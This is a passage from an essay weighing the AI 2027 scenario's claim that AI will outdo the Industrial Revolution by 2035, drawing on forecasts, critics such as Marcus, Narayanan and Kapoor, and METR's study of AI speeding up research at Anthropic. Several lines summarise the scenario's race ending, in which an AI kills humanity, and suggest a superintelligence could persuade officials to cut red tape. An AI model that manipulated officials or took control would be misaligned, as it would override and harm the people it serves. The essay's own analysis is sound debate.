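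More effort doesn't bring proportionally more progress, because discoveries get harder to make and researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. Allowing for both, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that making a century of progress in a decade requires research effort to grow about 600-fold by the end of the decade. In their conservative case, AI research effort grows fivefold a year once it matches human research effort, which is an increase of about ten-million-fold over ten years.

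The argument's weak point is physical work. Drug trials take time however clever the researchers are, and laboratories need equipment. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by raising the required increase to 10,000-fold, which still leaves a very large margin. But they assumed that adjustment rather than deriving it, and if experiments set a hard limit on the pace of research, a thousand times more thinking won't remove it.

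They reply that progress is an average across fields, so mathematics and computer science could make up for slower fields, even if medicine made no progress. This defends their claim of a century of progress in a decade but makes it less relevant to AI 2027's opening claim. A decade of astonishing mathematics would not obviously exceed the Industrial Revolution if people lived no longer and earned no more. The timing is also uncertain, since their decade begins when AI matches human research effort, which they considered likely within two decades.

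Some forecasters have judged AI's impact without using GDP. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked a panel to place AI in 2040 on a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance to "technology of the century", the level of electricity, 24% to "technology of the millennium", the level of agriculture, and 11% to "technology of the epoch", the level of the rise of humans. If the Industrial Revolution belongs with agriculture, they gave AI about a one in three chance of matching or exceeding it by 2040, five years after AI 2027's deadline, and an 11% chance of reaching a higher level.

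Output is an even worse measure of a catastrophe. In the race ending, production keeps soaring after the AI has killed everyone, and by 2035 its machines have launched trillions of tons of planetary material into space. Measured by output alone, this would be the greatest boom in history. Income per head would be meaningless because nobody would be left. Life expectancy is a better measure of the loss. Worldwide, it rose by some 40 years over about two centuries to reach 72, and in this scenario it falls to zero.

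## Weigh the objections and the replies

Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long doubted that today's methods will lead to AGI, complains that AI 2027's claim is "simply asserted, not argued for" and points out that it comes without references or metrics. He writes that mobile phones and the internet were "pretty big", but that it isn't obvious they had a greater impact than the Industrial Revolution. In the spring of 2025, he thought AI had mattered far less than either technology.

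He is right about the opening page and mostly right about the supplements. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to other critics, describes the Timelines Forecast as the team's case for when AI will start to improve itself, and the Takeoff Forecast as its case for a "profound jump in capabilities" afterwards. Neither forecast argues for the economic comparison. The scenario's passage on the robot economy comes closest, but Marcus objected that it assumes companies can readily convert car factories to make robots.

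The AI 2027 team does not appear to have answered him on this point. Its reply to other critics disputes six theses, including slow adoption and the impossibility of superintelligence, but none of them is about the comparison with the Industrial Revolution. Readers therefore have to piece together the argument that AI will automate AI research, this research will produce superintelligence, the superintelligence will design robots and factories, and these will multiply until they have changed the world more than industrialisation did. The team has argued at length for the first half of this argument but only briefly for the second.

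Marcus's comparison with phones is less persuasive. It concerns the AI of early 2025, whereas the claim is about superhuman AI, which, unlike a phone, could do people's jobs and design better versions of itself. The comparison is still a useful warning about base rates, since most technologies that people call revolutionary have far smaller effects than the Industrial Revolution did.

### Eight lottery tickets

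Marcus also tried to put a number on the scenario. He supposed that it needs eight unlikely things to happen, such as making AI reliable and particular political choices going a particular way. He gave each a 5% chance, which he considered generous, and treated them as independent:

0.05⁸ ≈ 0.00000000004

That is about one in 26 billion. He concluded that the chance of human-like pets replacing humanity within a decade, as happens in the race ending, is indistinguishable from zero.

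He chose the 5% for the sake of illustration, and the assumption of independence does most of the work. An AI that is very good at research would make several of the later breakthroughs more likely. If the first step had a 5% chance and each of the other seven had an 80% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the whole sequence would come to about 1%, some 270 million times his figure. (These numbers are illustrative too.)

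Even a correct calculation would apply only to the scenario's exact path, and the opening claim doesn't depend on that path. Marcus highly doubted that AGI would arrive within three years, but he left room for the claim when he wrote that he couldn't "absolutely promise you it won't happen in 10", since ten years would reach about the claim's deadline.

### How fast would it spread?

Even if superhuman AI arrives in time, it might change the economy too slowly for the claim to hold. Two weeks after AI 2027 appeared, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which predicts that AI's transformative effects will unfold "on the timescale of decades". By "normal" they mean that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, such as electricity.

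They distinguish between invention, innovation and diffusion, which is the spread of a technology through firms, institutions and daily life. In an example from a review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, building a new language model is invention, using it to power a better legal research tool is innovation, and widespread adoption of the tool by law firms is diffusion. Better models speed up invention but do much less to speed up diffusion, which depends on how quickly people learn, organisations reorganise and laws change.

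Much of the evidence comes from work where mistakes can cause serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. One hospital tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how fast developers could expand each round of testing on real roads. In a later post on their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor add that almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day.

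Narayanan and Kapoor mainly dispute the words "over the next decade" in the opening claim. They don't deny that AI could matter as much as the Industrial Revolution. *AI as Normal Technology* compares the present with the dawn of industrialisation, when it would have been useful to think about what an industrial world would look like, but futile to try to predict electricity or computers. In the joint essay in Asterisk, they say that AI could eventually take over most mental work, as industrial machines took over most physical labour. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *is ai as normal technology a misnomer*, suggests that the Industrial Revolution is too small a comparison even for this view, because people could turn to brain work when machines replaced muscle, and it is unclear what they would turn to next.

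The AI Futures Project replies that Narayanan and Kapoor are looking at the most cautious users, while the most aggressive ones set the pace of adoption. Hospitals took years to buy sepsis software, but doctors started using ChatGPT on their own. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. They consider most of doctors' other uses, such as transcribing dictated notes, too mundane to show that medicine has changed. The two surveys measure different things, and neither can show how fast people would adopt an AI that outperformed them at everything.

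A better point in the reply is that AI doesn't need to spread everywhere to have an enormous impact. In the scenario, the users who matter most are the AI companies, the government and the military. AI companies face little regulation, know how to use AI and already use it in their research. They could then use a superintelligence to overcome other obstacles, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape.

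Slow diffusion is a stronger objection to a boom by 2035 than to a disaster by 2035. A few users may be enough for AI to change who holds power or cause a catastrophe. A tenfold rise in world income would require AI to reach mines, power stations and factories across the world. The AI Futures Project concedes that there are more barriers here, especially where companies would have to build robots and refit factories, but it expects AI to help overcome them.

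### What the two sides agree on

In a joint Asterisk essay in November 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI would more or less be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. They also agreed that if someone developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, "things would not be normal at all".

They disagree about whether that will happen. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a company can build strong AGI in a laboratory. They think it would have to learn from the real world, which would limit its pace, and they expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. The other three see current systems as early forms of strong AGI and think superintelligence will more likely than not arrive within the decade.

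The agreement covers only strong AGI that someone has already deployed. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that a company had built strong AGI in 2030 and still expect its use to spread slowly. "Not normal" is also a weaker claim than "exceeding the Industrial Revolution", which they didn't endorse.

One of their shared predictions already looks doubtful. All five expected that in early 2029 the world would look much as it did in 2025, and that AI would not be able to discover new science independently. Less than a year later, by Todd's account, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem. Mathematics may not count as science here, and the AI may not have worked independently, since mathematicians and engineers were involved. But even AI 2027 forecast slower progress than this suggests.

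### Is AI on schedule?

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own AI 2027 predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that the quantities they had forecast were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace, and that most of their qualitative predictions were on track. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The best model scored 74.5% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, below the 85% they had predicted by mid-2025. In July 2026 they added that, with more data, the overall pace looked more like 75%.

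The authors chose how to weight the predictions, so neither percentage is precise. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have raised the February figure to 75%, but they considered that a worse method. The opening claim could still be true with a delay of this size. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that at 65% of the pace, the progression from automated coding to superintelligence would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029. When they allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, they got a range of mid-2028 to mid-2030, which still ends almost five years before April 2035.

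They have changed their forecasts more than their grades. In the Asterisk essay, Kokotajlo's median for strong AGI had moved from 2028 to 2030, Larsen's from 2031 to 2033 and Lifland's from 2031 to 2035. Lifland's new median was a problem for the opening claim because he now gave only about even odds that strong AGI would arrive by 2035, when its impact was already supposed to have exceeded the Industrial Revolution's.

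In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, again moved their median dates earlier for an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The length of coding task that AI could complete was doubling faster than they had thought, about every four months by Kokotajlo's estimate. Kokotajlo also reduced the length of task he thought an automated coder would need to handle, from three years of a person's work to one, because a new Anthropic model had impressed him.

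| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| Early 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

The rows use different milestones, so they are not directly comparable. A superhuman AI researcher is harder to build than an automated coder, so the last change is larger than it looks.

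Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published that last forecast on 10 November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, along with a 35% to 65% chance that AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows the work down by much. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the forecaster who expected the fastest progress, had given a superhuman AI researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Such large revisions, in both directions and within 20 months, are a reason to treat any of these dates as tentative.

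### A doubled pace at Anthropic

The main cause of the November revision was a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company appeared to have made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train the models, did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

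Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times what it would otherwise be, five months ahead of the scenario. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, so large an effect by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubling is larger than it sounds. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. AI improves through more training compute and through better algorithms. If each normally supplies half the progress, and only the algorithms speed up, algorithmic progress has to triple for the total to double. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where the two inputs matter equally,

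algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

so tripling algorithmic progress with the same computing power takes nine times as much labour. Cotra put the range at four to nine, then raised her estimate to about ten because the easiest ideas go first. Anthropic staff, in informal polls, reported that AI was speeding up their own work about 12-fold.

The estimate is shaky. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if models from other companies are included. It also rests largely on well-specified tasks that a computer can grade. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80%. Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards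 Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone could support a case for a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but he thinks the data on unreleased models rule that out.

The speed-up may also have a more ordinary explanation. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's models went through a similar doubling in 2024, when the company began training them to reason at length, and that AI agents were too weak at the time to have caused it. Anthropic may have had the same speed-up a year later, in which case it would be a one-off gain that doesn't compound.

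### From AI research to everything else

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), Tadepalli at first accepted METR's findings but then reconsidered. METR had ruled out training compute as an explanation for the acceleration, but not compute for experiments, and he argues that a company whose researchers suddenly became more productive would buy them more of it. In a second post, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), he calculates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50% once this extra compute is included. His correction is plausible, but he infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives rather than measuring it.

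He also doubts the staff polls. He calculates that if AI made each researcher even seven times faster, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median researcher would give up 40% of their colleagues, which he translates into a speed-up of about 1.3. But OpenAI asked what they would give up to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2, an older model that was already useful, so the total speed-up from AI is larger than 1.3.

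His more important objection would stand even if METR's estimate were exactly right. The study is about AI speeding up AI research, so it is not evidence that an AI which surpasses every AI researcher will soon surpass experts in everything else, which many sceptics dispute. Marcus had raised the same difficulty in 2025, when he argued that companies can generate endless practice problems in mathematics and coding because they can check the answers, but that nobody can do the same for questions like how a 30% tariff would affect the world economy. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise expect that AI which improves its own design would still lack what it can only learn from the world, although they admit that their view is more likely to be wrong if AI does begin to improve itself.

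The AI Futures Project answers that current AI learns slowly, but future AI need not. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, sometimes after only 10 or 20 hours at the wheel, so learning to drive doesn't inherently take the decades that self-driving cars needed. Automated researchers could work on making AI learn from fewer examples, and ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of daily conversations already contain a great deal of information about people. These points show that faster learning is possible, but not that automated researchers would achieve it quickly. Faster learning also helps little when the experiment itself is slow, as in a drug trial.

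Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but says he hasn't thought about it enough to take a side. His conclusion is about 2027, but the opening claim allows much more time. With the scenario's most favourable growth figures, the boom could begin as late as the start of 2032 and still multiply output tenfold by April 2035. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives at the end of 2027, that leaves about four years for AI to master everything else and for people to start building the robot economy. Tadepalli's objection defeats the claim only if the bottleneck lasts longer than that, even with automated researchers working on it throughout.

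A deliberate slowdown could also use up those years. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, called in September 2026 for the industry to improve its models more slowly. Lifland and colleagues went further in the post containing their forecast, urging an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe. If governments and companies took that advice, the claim could prove wrong because of a slowdown its authors would welcome.
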